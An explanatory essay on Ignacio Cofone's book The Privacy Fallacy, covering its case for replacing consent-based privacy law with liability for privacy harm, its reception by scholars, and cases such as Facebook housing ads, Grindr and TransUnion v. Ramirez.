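# Ignacio Cofone's The Privacy Fallacy: its argument and how scholars received it

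## The book, its author and the law it criticises

*The Privacy Fallacy* (2023), by Ignacio Cofone, is a legal study of why privacy law does so little to restrain companies that profit from personal data. Cofone argues that the law goes wrong by borrowing its logic from contract, treating a company's use of people's data as lawful if the company announces it and they agree. His core premise is that privacy law should instead rest on concepts from tort law, which compensates people for harm others do to them, whether or not there was an agreement.

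Cofone uses "privacy law" to mean the rules on collecting, processing and sharing personal information, which Europeans usually call data protection law. He focuses on the private sector, including search engines, social networks, makers of connected household devices, and data brokers, which are firms that buy data about people, combine it and sell the resulting profiles. In the book's *Introduction* (2023), he says existing law assumes that people can make free and rational decisions about their data that leave them better off, and that legislators can write rules that foresee and prevent harm. He thinks both assumptions are false. He therefore argues that companies should be held responsible for what their use of data does to people, even if they have sent every notice and followed every procedure that the rules require.

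Cofone has degrees in both common law and civil law, a doctorate in law from Yale and a joint PhD from Hamburg and Rotterdam. When the book appeared, he was an associate professor at McGill University in Montreal, where he held the Canada Research Chair in AI Law and Data Governance. He is now Professor of Law and Regulation of AI at Oxford, according to the university's profile, *Professor Ignacio Cofone*. In 2020 he wrote a report for Canada's federal privacy regulator on how to reform the country's privacy statute. According to McGill University's *Ignacio Cofone shortlisted for 2023 Donner Prize*, a later reform proposal before Parliament adopted most of the report's main recommendations.

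### Contract and tort

Contract law governs voluntary exchange. When someone takes a coat to a dry cleaner with posted prices, for example, both sides know what each will give and get. Lawyers call this shared understanding a "meeting of the minds". If the coat comes back ruined, the cleaner has broken the agreement and owes the customer compensation.

Tort law applies even between people who have never dealt with each other. When a driver knocks down a cyclist, the two have no agreement, and a court asks whether the driver took reasonable care, whether the driving caused the injury, and what the injury cost. Cofone thinks data practices are more like this than like a transaction between a customer and a business, because people do not know what they are giving up and many of the companies that hold their data have never had any contact with them. He prefers to compare data practices to environmental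 damage, where one activity harms many people at once.

The choice between the two also determines who decides whether a company may act. Jane Bambauer, an American law professor, explains the difference in *How to Get the Property Out of Privacy Law* (2024), an article on the wider debate. If the company needs a person's consent, one of the two interested parties has the final word. Under a tort rule, a disinterested public body weighs the benefits and risks, and a court usually does so only after the alleged harm has occurred. Bambauer calls the consent-based approach "property" and Cofone calls it "contract", but both labels refer to much the same feature, the individual's power of veto. She describes Cofone's earlier article *Beyond Data Ownership* (2021) as one of the best critiques of the property approach, but adds that she and Cofone emphasise different problems within the tort approach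 they share.

Bambauer recounts that the first privacy claims Americans could bring against private parties were tort claims. Courts limited these to "outrageous" intrusions and disclosures that would offend a reasonable person, so people were otherwise free to observe each other and to gossip. Legislators began to organise privacy law around individual control later, with the arrival of the computer.

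### From the fair information principles to the GDPR

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare, worried about computerised records, proposed a short code of practice. Organisations should not keep secret databases of personal records, and they should keep their data reliable and guard against misuse. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how the organisation uses it, correct it, and stop the organisation from using it for a new purpose without their consent. These rules became known as the fair information principles. The OECD, a group of mostly rich industrial countries, adopted a version in 1980, and most privacy statutes since then have built on them. The principles put some duties on organisations but leave much of the supervision to individuals.

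In the United States this individual role shrank in practice to notice and choice, under which a company discloses its data practices and the person's agreement makes them lawful. For example, a weather app asks for a phone's location, and its privacy policy mentions that it shares data with "partners". Once the user taps "I agree", the sharing may begin. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive or unfair practices, so a company is much safer legally if it follows its published policy than if it breaks it. Some sectors, such as health care, have their own federal statutes, and states such as California have passed broader ones, but several attempts at a general federal privacy law have failed. Cofone quotes the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Lior Strahilevitz, who concluded that American data privacy law had been "subsumed by consumer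 contract law".

Officials have often described the aim in these terms. Cofone's first chapter, *The Traditionalist Approach to Privacy*, collects examples: a White House initiative that promised people "clear and simple choices" about their data, a Canadian government statement from the 1990s that ranked notice and consent as the core values of any privacy code, and European Parliament press releases according to which people should have "full control over their data". Press releases are better evidence of what officials hoped for than of how a statute works, and this matters most for Europe.

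The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force in the European Union since 2018, starts from a stricter presumption than American law. It makes handling personal data unlawful unless the company or agency has one of six recognised grounds. An online bookshop can routinely rely on four of them. It may use a customer's address to deliver a parcel because the contract of sale requires it, and keep the invoice because tax law requires it. It may screen payments for fraud because it has a legitimate interest in doing so, provided the customer's interests do not outweigh it. It will normally need consent to send a marketing email to someone who has never bought anything. The other two grounds, which rarely concern a shop, are protecting someone's vital interests, as when a hospital looks up an unconscious patient's records, and carrying out a public task, as when a city keeps a register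 of school pupils.

People also have rights against whoever holds their data. They can ask to see it, correct it, move it to another service or, within limits, have it deleted (the "right to be forgotten"). They can object to some uses, and they have some protection against important decisions made entirely by computer.

So consent is formally one of six equally ranked grounds. Cofone still argues that European law, like American law, depends on individual consent and control, "as if the relationships were in a market", though he thinks this is most extreme in the United States. His criticism of control is broader than his criticism of consent and extends to rights such as deleting or moving one's data. These rights protect only the people who use them, and he regards them as patches on a contractual system.

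Bambauer overstates the role of consent when she reads the GDPR as a consent-first law, under which a company that wants to reuse data for a new purpose must ask the person again unless one of a few narrow exceptions applies. The regulation also allows reuse for a purpose compatible with the original one. Her reading fits advertising better. In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta, the owner of Facebook, could not rely on its legitimate interests to justify behavioural advertising, which is chosen on the basis of what each user does online. For companies that depend on targeted advertising, consent matters far more than its place as one of six legal grounds for using data would suggest.

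The GDPR has its own liability rule, which lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of the regulation. Cofone objects that rules of this type apply only when a company has broken a procedure or a promise, and a company can do a good deal of harm without breaking either. He does not want to scrap the whole regulation. In *Is Our Privacy Law Ready for the Age of AI?* (2026), a podcast interview for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he said he would like less attention to cookie banners and terms of service and more to existing GDPR principles that he considers underused, including fairness and data protection by design, the duty to build safeguards into a system from the start.

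### The plan of the book

Cambridge University Press released the book in November 2023 with a 2024 copyright date, so both years appear in citations. It has 172 pages of text and about 70 of notes. Chapters 1 to 5 explain why the present law fails. They begin with the choice-based system and its origin in the fair information principles, then examine two beliefs that support that system (that people make rational decisions about privacy, and that they do not care much about it). They go on to discuss why consent cannot work as intended, manipulative design, and the procedural rules and individual rights of data protection law. Chapters 6 and 7 propose liability for privacy harm as the alternative, first justifying it and then explaining how to implement it through statutes, local tort law and class actions. Regulators would still have a role, focused on risks that affect the whole data economy.

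Readers who come to the book for a new definition of privacy will not find one. Scholars have variously tied privacy to intimacy, autonomy, personhood and trust, and Cofone declines to choose among them. He argues that he has no need to, because every one of these theories accepts that there is something in privacy worth protecting. If there is, then someone can damage it, and a law of liability needs only that much to get started. He sees a practical advantage here as well, since people who disagree about the nature of privacy could still support the same reform. (The "fallacy" of the title is the habit of calling privacy valuable in itself while protecting people only against tangible consequences of losing it.)

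The argument is sound within limits, but Cofone's neutrality among theories of privacy is only partial. An old and influential family of theories, which Bambauer traces to writers of the 1960s and 1970s such as Alan Westin and Charles Fried, defines privacy as control over information about oneself. Someone who holds that view can agree with Cofone that privacy is worth protecting and still think that asking permission is the natural way to protect it. Cofone came closer to taking sides in the Institute for Ethics in AI interview, where he said that privacy needs to be framed in terms of preventing exploitation and "not just control over information".

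### Reception

The reviews began in 2024. Scott Skinner-Thompson reviewed the book that June for Jotwell, a site whose full name, *The Journal of Things We Like (Lots)*, reflects its favourable tone. D. Bantz rated it "highly recommended" in *Choice*, an American review journal for academic libraries. Christopher D'Souza's *Book Review of The Privacy Fallacy* (2024) appeared in the *Canadian Journal of Law and Technology*, and Michael Conklin's *The Outer Limits of Digital Privacy Protections* (2024) in the *Dickinson Law Review*. Frank Pasquale's *Ignacio Cofone, The Privacy Fallacy* (2025) followed in the *Journal of Law and Political Economy*.

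Two group discussions examined the book in more detail. In December 2024 the American legal blog Balkinization ran a symposium of ten posts, with an introduction by its founder, Jack Balkin of Yale, and contributions from Pasquale, Claudia Haupt, Alicia Solow-Niederman, Yan Shvartzshnaider, Nikita Aggarwal, Nikolas Guggenberger, Elettra Bietti, Elana Zeide and Margot Kaminski. Cofone replied in two parts in February 2025. A workshop on the book in Montreal on 14 March 2025 led to a special issue of the law journal *Lex Electronica*, with five contributions and an *Introduction to the special issue* (2026) by its editor, Nicolas Vermeys. *Lex Electronica*'s *About (and Around) Ignacio Cofone's The Privacy Fallacy* (2026) covers subjects from health law and gender to the recurring belief that privacy is already dead.

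The book has won one prize, the 2024 Canadian Book Club Award for Nonfiction/Education, which volunteer readers decide by vote (Canadian Book Club Awards, 2025). The publisher's page instead lists a 2025 award for "Best Book in Canadian Studies-Nonfiction/Education" from the Canadian Studies Network, an association of academics. This looks like a mix-up, because the Network's *Best Book in Canadian Studies (2024)* describes a prize for scholarly books primarily about Canada, with no Nonfiction/Education category, and Carleton University reports that the 2024 award went to Anne Trépanier. Amy Tyler's *Canadian Book Club Awards Winners Part 2*, a podcast interview with Cofone about the win, also credits the book club awards.

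The book was also one of five shortlisted for the 2023 Donner Prize, which recognises Canadian writing on public policy. *Who Owns Outer Space?*, by Michael Byers and Aaron Boley, won. The book was longlisted for a prize awarded by the Inner Temple, one of London's barristers' societies, but did not make the shortlist of four in 2025.

Most of the known responses to *The Privacy Fallacy* come from privacy scholars, and many were invited. None of the known reviews is by an economist, a lawyer for the technology industry or a declared defender of consent. Many of the reviewers also knew the work beforehand. In the book's acknowledgements, Cofone thanks seven of the ten symposium authors, as well as Skinner-Thompson and Vermeys, for commenting on the manuscript or discussing its ideas. Such ties are ordinary in a small field, and several of them still raised objections. But few people in this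 group were likely to defend consent, so their agreement that it has failed is weak evidence, and their doubts about his remedy deserve more weight.

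## Why individual choice fails to protect people

In the first five chapters of *The Privacy Fallacy*, Cofone argues that people cannot protect themselves by giving or refusing consent, or by using their legal rights over data. His argument rests on six premises, though he does not present it as a list.

1. People cannot know the risks they accept. In his first chapter, Cofone cites Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor, who estimated that the average person would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website and app they used. Reading would help little anyway, because most policies are too vague or too intricate to follow, and they differ so much that one is no guide to the next. Cofone (2026), in *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer*, adds that more than half of Americans think a company with a privacy policy may not trade their data at all.

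2. Companies design their interfaces to steer the answer. A website may display a large button for accepting cookies and hide the option to read without them. Designs that push people into choices against their own interests are known as dark patterns. Laws that require users to opt in, where they previously had to opt out, change less than legislators hoped, because the company that wants the data still designs the screen.

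3. Much of what companies know never passes through consent. They draw inferences, which are conclusions about a person based statistically on other data, often data about other people. Someone who has never used TikTok or Instagram is still predictable from users who resemble them, so, as Cofone (2024), in *Harm and Power in the Information Economy*, points out, anyone who agrees to share data also gives away information about others. Data also come in bundles. April Cox, an American job applicant, took an employer's drug test, which revealed that she was taking methadone to recover from a past addiction. Consent rules do not cover de-identified data either, meaning records without names and other identifying details.

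4. Companies gain by acting against people who have already agreed. Economists speak of moral hazard when one party takes more risk because another bears the cost, as when a driver parks carelessly once the car is insured. After the click, a company profits from each further use or sale of the data, while the user bears the added risk of a leak or misuse. Users rarely find out in time to punish the company by leaving.

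5. Rights of access, correction and deletion become chores. People have to use them one company at a time. Cofone considers these rights desirable, but says they burden the people they are meant to protect.

6. Procedural rules let harmful firms comply. A firm can appoint a data protection officer, assess the privacy impact of its products, publish an accurate policy and still do harm. Large firms also absorb the paperwork more easily than new competitors do. Cofone doubts that legislators could solve this by banning harmful practices in advance, since most harm depends on what a company later infers and how it uses the result.

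The premise about inference matters most to the argument, because even a perfectly informed person using an interface that doesn't deceive them could not consent on behalf of everyone else their data reveal something about. Better labels could make people more aware of the risks, and a ban on dark patterns could make interfaces less deceptive, but neither would solve this problem.

### Whether people care

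A defender of the present system might reply that people understand the bargain well enough and do not much mind it. They say privacy matters but give their data away for very little, a pattern known as the privacy paradox. In one experiment Cofone describes, nearly 90% of respondents said they were highly concerned about privacy, and almost 90% agreed to give their full name and address in exchange for a loyalty card.

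Cofone (2023), in *Privacy Myths*, the book's second chapter, denies that it is a paradox for people to say they value privacy yet give away personal information. He argues that people do value privacy, but they cannot estimate the risks they face, and companies design the screens to get them to agree. If people did not care, he says in McGill University's *Expert*, a notice for journalists, "corporations wouldn't have to manipulate us". Daniel Solove had already rejected the privacy paradox in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox* (2021) because it confuses a general attitude with a decision in a particular context. Someone can care a great deal about privacy and still see no harm in giving one shop their address.

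Cofone's 2026 article tests his explanation against a rival one, temptation, in which an immediate reward leads people to make disclosures they later regret. He offered 357 Americans a choice of Starbucks vouchers, worth $7 if a promotional website could publish their name and favourite drink and $5 if it could not. They could choose at once or wait a week for more information about the website, and the vouchers arrived on the same date either way. People who fear temptation should pay to commit to the private option early, while those who are unsure of the risk should pay to postpone the choice. Cofone therefore charged one group a dollar for waiting, charged another a dollar for choosing at once, and let a third do either for free.

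Without a charge, 22% of people waited to choose. Charging a dollar for an immediate choice raised this to 61%, while charging a dollar for waiting lowered it only to 14%, a change too small to be statistically significant. Cofone relies more on these shifts than on how many people paid. Seventeen people paid to wait, and 12 (10%) paid to lock in the private voucher immediately. He concludes that people value flexibility more than commitment, and hence that uncertainty drives their choices more than temptation does.

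This comparison is weaker evidence against apathy than it looks. People with no interest in flexibility or commitment would also wait if waiting earned them an extra dollar, and a share that starts at 22% has much more room to rise than to fall. In the group that lost the dollar by choosing at once, another 29% still took the disclosure voucher immediately, perhaps because they wanted to be done with it. Publishing someone's favourite coffee also involves little of the uncertainty about resale and inference that the theory is meant to explain. Cofone has better evidence against apathy in earlier experiments, which found that people choose more protective options when privacy information is easy to see.

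His explanation is also hard to reconcile with the book. If uncertainty is the problem, reducing it should help, so the article recommends clearer disclosure of inferences and data sales, standard privacy labels and a right to be forgotten that lets people reverse earlier choices. The book calls that right a "band-aid solution" and cites evidence that simpler privacy policies neither improve understanding nor change what people choose. The conflict is smaller if the disclosures are not mainly for users, and Cofone does want a detailed, machine-readable layer for regulators, auditors and researchers. Shvartzshnaider (2024), in *Privacy Inserts*, makes a related proposal, modelled on the information sheets that come with medicines. Cofone welcomes it as a collective mechanism that would reduce the burden on each user.

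People may also look apathetic because they have given up. Penney (2026), in *Privacy Fallacies and Fatalism*, traces the belief that privacy is dead or dying through early photography, databases, the internet and AI. He attributes the belief to opaque new technologies, the impossibility of managing one's own privacy, public apathy, and doubts about harms that leave no tangible trace. This supports Cofone's view that people who hand over their data are not necessarily indifferent. But Penney writes of "perceived or actual" apathy, which allows that some people may really not care, and some surely don't. Cofone's argument is compatible with this, since their indifference does not entitle companies to learn about everyone else.

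### Facebook's housing advertisements

In 2016 journalists found that Facebook let advertisers filter who saw their advertisements by race, gender and nationality, and that marketers were using the filters to keep housing advertisements from non-white users. The National Fair Housing Alliance, an American civil rights organisation, sued, and Facebook agreed to remove its "ethnic affinity" filter. Cofone says in the book's introduction that this "hardly made a difference". Advertisers could no longer select Latino users directly, but they could select people who liked Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network. They could also use an interest in gay tourism websites as a proxy for sexual orientation. Facebook offered more than 5,000 categories of user, so advertisers had many substitutes for any category it removed.

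Suppose a woman likes Telemundo's page because she follows one of its series. She has accepted Facebook's terms, and she may even know that the company uses likes to target advertising. But she has no reason to expect this one to serve as a marker of her ethnicity, and she will never learn of the flat that an advertiser chose not to show her. Her case supports the premises that people cannot know the risks and that inferences escape consent. It also fits moral hazard, because Facebook earned money from the targeting after she had agreed, and she bore the cost. Her right to correct her data would not help, since the like is accurate. And Facebook could comply with a demand to remove one named category while advertisers carried on as before. (The example has little to do with dark patterns.)

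AI makes such proxies harder to find and remove. A human advertiser has to think of a proxy such as Telemundo, but a statistical model can combine hundreds of weak signals, none of which looks like ethnicity, and compare them with data about similar people. It can then sort users along ethnic lines even if nobody intended it and no filter is labeled with an ethnicity.

Cofone concludes that Facebook had enough power to discriminate while complying with both privacy law and antidiscrimination law. His claim is stronger for privacy law, because American housing law can also cover practices that have a discriminatory effect without a discriminatory purpose. Later settlements also went beyond the ethnic filter. Under a settlement in March 2019, Facebook stopped advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting people by age, gender or postcode, and restricted the other categories they could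 use. A 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department covered the algorithm that decides who sees a housing advertisement. Users' consent had not prevented the discrimination, but enforcing a substantive prohibition did address at least some of the proxies.

### Health data

Health information has its own American statute, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), but it mainly binds health care providers and insurers, and people now reveal a great deal about their health elsewhere. Haupt (2024), in *Asking the Right Questions*, notes that people ask Google about a billion health questions every day. She adds that a chatbot designed for medical use must follow HIPAA's privacy rule, but one outside the health care setting need not, even if a user confides in it as they would in a therapist. A therapist would have a legal duty to keep the conversation private.

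HIPAA also lets hospitals share records more freely once they have removed the identifying details. Haupt rejects the two assumptions behind this rule, that nobody can restore the patient's identity and that the remaining data are safe to use. Someone can sometimes re-identify a patient by matching the remaining details, such as age, region and a rare diagnosis, against a dataset that includes names. Even if the records stay anonymous, a company can use them to draw conclusions about other people with similar characteristics. In *A Roadmap Out of Health Law's Privacy Fallacy for the AI Age*, Haupt (2026) extends the criticism to data brokers and to companies that infer illness from ordinary online behaviour.

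A 2019 study that Haupt cites examined 36 leading apps for depression and for quitting smoking. It found that 29 sent data to services run by Facebook or Google, but only 12 of those disclosed this in their privacy policies. The other 17 did not meet even the modest standard of notice and choice, so they are evidence of weak enforcement as much as of a bad rule. The 12 that disclosed it are better evidence for Cofone, because their users had formally agreed and their data still went to the same companies.

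### What scholars already accepted

Most of the reviewers already accepted that notice and choice has failed. Haupt remarks that recognising the false assumptions behind de-identification "is not new". In *Valuing Privacy Harms while Structuring Data Governance*, Pasquale (2024) places the book in a rapidly growing literature. In *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference*, Zeide (2024) finds the case against individual control and procedural compliance convincing. Skinner-Thompson, writing in Jotwell, agrees that companies cajole people into giving up privacy they care about. D'Souza finds the book's "true value" in what it adds to the understanding of privacy law's failures, a line Cambridge University Press quotes on its page for the book. Cofone presents the book as building on earlier critiques.

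Scholars agree much less about control as an ideal. Birnhack (2023), in *In Defense of Privacy-As-Control (Properly Understood)*, says that audiences roll their eyes when it is mentioned at the main American conference of privacy scholars but nod at the European counterpart. He thinks the American criticism is mostly mistaken. Two participants in the debate over Cofone's book accept much of his diagnosis but resist his conclusion.

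### Consent as permission

Guggenberger (2024), in *Privacy Beyond Consent*, agrees that notice and choice provides neither notice nor choice, but he objects to calling consent contractual. A contract binds people in the future, whereas the GDPR lets them withdraw consent to the use of their data at any time. He compares this to consent to medical treatment or sex, which is valid only while it lasts. American law sometimes works similarly. HIPAA, for example, generally lets patients revoke an authorisation and limits when providers can require one for treatment.

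Guggenberger is right about the law, but the distinction does not undermine most of Cofone's premises. A revocable permission can be as uninformed as a binding promise. Someone who withdraws it may stop future use of their data, but cannot easily undo a sale or retract an inference, and cannot control what other people's data reveal about them. Cofone himself also stresses that privacy policies lack the mutual understanding a real contract needs. The term "contract model" describes the assumption that data use is a fair exchange better than it describes European consent.

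Guggenberger's other objection is more damaging because it concerns results. Illinois and Texas require companies to obtain consent before they collect biometric data such as fingerprints and face scans. He reports that companies have withdrawn several products in response and have paid billions of dollars in fines, so the consent requirement has in effect limited what they do with data. Lawmakers could go much further and require a platform to sit down with each user before showing them a personalised advertisement, just as anaesthetists have to explain the risks to each patient before surgery. No platform could do that for millions of people, so Guggenberger argues that requiring real consent would end the practice.

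This is good evidence that a consent rule can restrain companies, though it does not show how much of the effect came from consent itself. Illinois lets individuals sue for fixed sums without proving a further injury, and Texas allows its attorney general to seek large penalties for each violation. Companies might have ignored the same consent rule if the sanctions had been weaker. It is also unusually easy to ask permission for a face scan, because the kind of data is known and it is collected at a definite moment. A rule of this type would not have protected the woman who liked Telemundo.

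Cofone (2025) replies in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 1* that he does not consider consent unimportant, but rejects "online agreements-at-scale", which in his view do not amount to meaningful consent. This concedes a good deal in principle, because Guggenberger quotes a passage from the book according to which data protection law would ideally "abandon consent provisions", and such a law would drop consent requirements for the anaesthetist's conversation as well as the cookie banner. It concedes much less in practice, because nearly all the consent that companies collect online comes from mass agreements, which Guggenberger also thinks are worthless. Cofone adds that consent-based safeguards are "underinclusive" because they miss harm done through inference. That justifies adding other safeguards, but is a poor reason to abolish strict consent rules where they work.

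### Control as a continuing process

In *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control*, Zeitouni (2026) separates three criticisms that are easy to confuse: that notice and choice does not work, that individuals cannot manage their own privacy in modern digital systems, and that control may not deserve its place as a central value of privacy law. Zeitouni acknowledges the flaws Cofone finds in consent-based law but wants to keep control as a central value. Drawing on social and behavioural science, Zeitouni argues that people need a sense of control to act autonomously, form an identity and deal with others. Zeitouni therefore concludes that the law should treat control as a continuing process in which people adjust their boundaries over time, and should combine it with protections that do not depend on individual action.

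Cofone's premises do not refute this. They show that people have little control under present conditions, but control may still be worth having. The premises do create difficulties for Zeitouni's alternative. Negotiating continually with hundreds of companies would give people even more chores, and a company can give people a sense of control with a settings page that changes very little. The proposal would need controls that take almost no effort and alter what companies do. In his 2026 article, Cofone moves some way in this direction, and on this point he is now closer to Zeitouni than to his own book. He recommends alerts when a company changes how it uses data, and he values deletion because it lets people revise a choice once its risks become clearer.

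## What counts as a privacy harm

If consent cannot separate acceptable uses of people's data from unacceptable ones, the law needs another test, and Cofone proposes harm. In data breach lawsuits, judges tend to look for lost money, a lost job or a physical injury, but Cofone thinks a person can suffer a privacy harm without any of these. He also thinks that people who value privacy but deny this contradict themselves.

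### The privacy fallacy

Cofone uses "privacy fallacy" for a combination of beliefs: that privacy is valuable in itself, that only tangible consequences such as financial or physical harm count as real when protecting people, and that preventing those consequences therefore protects privacy well enough. The first belief contradicts the second because, if privacy is valuable in itself, someone who loses it loses something valuable even if nothing else happens to them.

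Cofone's starkest example is Tyler Clementi, a first-year student at Rutgers University whose roommate used a webcam in 2010 to spy on him with another man. Clementi killed himself soon after. Anyone who thinks preventing the suicide would have solved the invasion of privacy commits the fallacy, because the roommate would still have spied on him.

Cofone also attributes the privacy fallacy to people who say that privacy matters in general but that nobody with "nothing to hide" need worry in a particular case. They may not be committing it, because something can be valuable in itself even if not every small loss of it matters, and Cofone agrees that many losses of privacy are harmless.

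The contradiction is real but easy to avoid. A judge could accept that a secret recording wrongs a person even if it causes no tangible loss, yet award nothing because they can't tell whether the right sum is $50 or $50,000 and would rather not guess. This judge doubts only that courts can measure intangible harm, which is consistent with valuing privacy in itself. Similarly, people can value friendship without wanting courts to award damages for betraying it.

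The judge must still give up the belief that preventing tangible consequences is enough, and so has a reason to want some other protection, such as fines. Courts also put figures on pain and damaged reputations, even though these are hard to measure. Citron and Solove (2022) add that the need for proof depends on the purpose of a lawsuit. A court has to know what a victim lost in order to compensate them, but may not need to know this to deter a company. So Cofone's logical argument refutes the view that all harm is tangible. To answer those who only doubt the courts, he has to show that judges can recognise intangible harm and set reasonable damages for it.

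### Loss, harm and consequences

Cofone distinguishes privacy losses, privacy harms and consequential harms, which courts often treat as the same thing. A privacy loss is a matter of fact and occurs when someone learns more about a person or becomes more certain of what they already know. It may be welcome, as when a patient loses privacy to her doctor. A privacy harm is a wrong, which the book defines, in a passage Zeide quotes, as producing "unjustified privacy losses for others for private gain", against privacy's socially recognised value. A consequential harm is an injury that results from the loss, such as fraud, discrimination or lost reputation.

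If a pharmacy chain sells a list of customers who buy antidepressants, the privacy loss is what the buyer learns about them. The sale is a privacy harm if nothing justifies it. If an employer gets the list and fires someone because of it, the firing is a consequential harm. Zeide compares privacy harm to battery, the tort of unlawfully touching someone, which is wrong because it violates a person's autonomy, whether or not it injures them.

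In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2010), Calo divided privacy harms differently, into the unwelcome feeling of being watched and the use of information against the person it concerns. If a broker analyses a woman's data without her knowledge but has not yet used it against her, her case fits neither category. Cofone's idea of privacy harm can include it.

### Loss as a change in probability

Cofone and Robertson (2018) describe privacy loss mathematically in *Privacy Harms*. In their example, Ben is considering hiring Abby and wants to know how good an employee she would be. He starts with a rough estimate based on workers in general, then learns details such as where she studied and how many jobs she has had. After each one, he updates his estimate using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Abby's privacy is the standard deviation of Ben's estimate,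 which measures how spread out the plausible values are. Her privacy loss is how much that spread shrinks.

On this account, privacy is a matter of degree, and a fact is not simply secret or public. The same clue can reduce privacy more or less depending on what the observer already knows. Cofone and Robertson note that in strip poker, removing a second sock reveals less than removing the first.

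An invented example shows how an inference can reveal something that nobody disclosed. A supermarket has 10,000 customers, and 5% of them (500 people) have a certain medical condition. A particular shopping pattern appears in 60% of those who have it, which is 300 people, and in 5% of those who do not, which is 475. So 775 customers show the pattern, and 300 of them have the condition. When the supermarket sees the pattern in one woman's purchases, its estimate that she has the condition rises from 5% to about 39%:

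(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.39

Most people would say that she has lost privacy, at least if she has the condition, but by the 2018 measure she has gained some. At 5% the supermarket was nearly sure she did not have it, and at 39% it is much less sure either way, so the standard deviation rises from about 0.22 to 0.49. Cofone and Robertson accept this result for a lurid allegation about David Cameron, the former British prime minister, that most people had never considered. They say the allegation gave him more privacy, even if it was true, and treat the harm as damage to his reputation. The same result is hard to accept for the shopper if she has the condition, because the supermarket has moved closer to the truth about her health.

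The model can be repaired in two ways. One is to average the supermarket's uncertainty over all 10,000 customers. This average (measured by the variance) falls by about a fifth, because the supermarket is now surer that the 9,225 customers without the pattern are healthy. The other is to measure how much probability the observer gives to the truth. By that measure, the 300 customers who have the condition and show the pattern have lost privacy, but the 475 healthy customers who show it have not, because the supermarket has become more wrong about them. The book's looser definition, which requires only that someone comes to know more, is compatible with either repair.

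### From loss to harm

In the book's sixth chapter, *Pervasive Data Harms*, Cofone (2023) asks courts to separate harmful privacy losses from benign ones by their context and the social values at stake. According to Zeide, courts should consider who is involved, what type of information it is, and how the company collected, processed or shared it. They should then ask whether the practice undermines what privacy protects, including autonomy, trust, intimacy and democratic self-government.

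This test depends heavily on the idea of exploitation. In *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2*, Cofone (2025) says that any surveillance at work reduces employees' privacy, but that it harms their privacy only when it is exploitative. The book defines informational exploitation as profiting from people's information with disregard for the harm this does them. If "harm" here means privacy harm, the definition is circular. Cofone's reply suggests a way to avoid the circularity, which is to say that a company disrespects people when it profits in a way that increases their risk of material harm. But this makes privacy harm depend on tangible consequences again. The theory then differs from the usual legal approach mainly in that the consequences need not have happened yet.

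In one of the book's examples, Google improves its estimate of what someone would pay for a flight. Suppose, using invented figures, that Google first estimates a traveller's limit at between $300 and $900, then at between $550 and $650 after watching her searches. The 2018 model works well here because the range only narrows. She has lost privacy even if she never finds out and pays the same fare as everyone else.

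Whether this harms her depends on how the estimate is used. If Google uses it to hide flights she cannot afford, few people would object. If it helps an airline charge her $640 for a $500 seat, the airline profits at her expense, and the extra $140 is a consequential harm. If no one has used the estimate yet, it is unclear under Cofone's test whether she has been harmed.

### Grindr

Grindr, a dating app used mainly by gay and bisexual men, is a much clearer case. In 2018 journalists reported that it had passed users' HIV status to two software companies that helped it test and improve the app. Users had shared this information with other users on their profiles, so a law that covered only secrets would have given them little protection.

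All three of Cofone's factors count against Grindr. It held a position of trust among a vulnerable group, the information about users' HIV status was extremely sensitive, and users had disclosed it to possible partners, not to software suppliers. According to Zeide, Cofone concludes that Grindr exploited its position, violating both its users' autonomy and the collective value of safe spaces for marginalised communities. Establishing this harm doesn't require showing that a user lost a job. Grindr replied at the time that it had never sold the data and that its suppliers were bound to confidentiality. This makes it harder to say that Grindr profited directly from the disclosure, but it doesn't explain why the suppliers needed the information.

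Norway's data protection authority later fined Grindr over a different practice. The company had given advertisers data such as users' locations, along with the fact that they used Grindr, which the regulator treated as information about their sexual orientation. The regulator proposed a fine of 100 million kroner (about €9.6 million) in January 2021, a figure some accounts still give, but imposed 65 million kroner (about €6.5 million) that December. Oslo District Court upheld the fine in 2024. The regulator fined Grindr because it lacked valid consent, so here too a consent rule worked without anyone having to prove harm.

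### TransUnion v. Ramirez

TransUnion, a large American credit-reporting agency, sold a service that checked people's names against a government list of suspected terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. It compared only first and last names, so it flagged many people who merely shared a name with someone on the list. Sergio Ramirez learned he had been flagged when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to follow reasonable procedures to keep reports accurate.

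In 2021 the US Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that only 1,853 of the 8,185 people suing TransUnion could claim damages for the false alerts, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 lacked standing, the right to bring a case in federal court, because there was no evidence that TransUnion had sent their reports to anyone. The court required a concrete harm with a "close relationship" to one that courts have traditionally recognised. It compared the alerts to defamation and reasoned that a defamatory letter harms nobody if the writer keeps it in a drawer.

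Solove and Citron (2021) argue in *Standing and Privacy Harms* that the decision essentially nullified individuals' right to sue under many privacy laws, though state courts need not follow it. Hua (2026) points out that data privacy statutes are especially vulnerable to this test because they often create new kinds of injury.

In his 2022 article *Privacy Standing*, Cofone says the court handled the question poorly. He proposes that judges ask first whether privacy was lost, then whether the loss was a harm, and finally whether tort law or a statute makes the harm actionable. But the claims of the 6,332 might fail at the first step, because no one learns more about a person from a false label, and there was no evidence that anyone outside TransUnion had seen the labels.

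In earlier work, Cofone and Robertson similarly argue that only two of the four American privacy torts protect privacy: those against intruding on people's private lives and publishing private facts about them. The other two, which cover portraying someone in a false light and using their name or image commercially, deal with false signals and so protect reputation. By this reasoning, the label harmed the reputations of the 1,853 people and put those of the 6,332 at risk, but did not itself reduce either group's privacy.

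Cofone could answer that TransUnion exploited all 8,185 people, since it sold a carelessly made product and left them to bear the risk. That describes the wrong well, but his definition of privacy harm still requires a privacy loss. *Privacy Standing* also argues, as Caprice Roberts describes in her Jotwell review, that courts should defer to Congress when it creates a right. This argument supports him better, because Congress can give people a right to accurate records whether or not inaccuracy invades their privacy.

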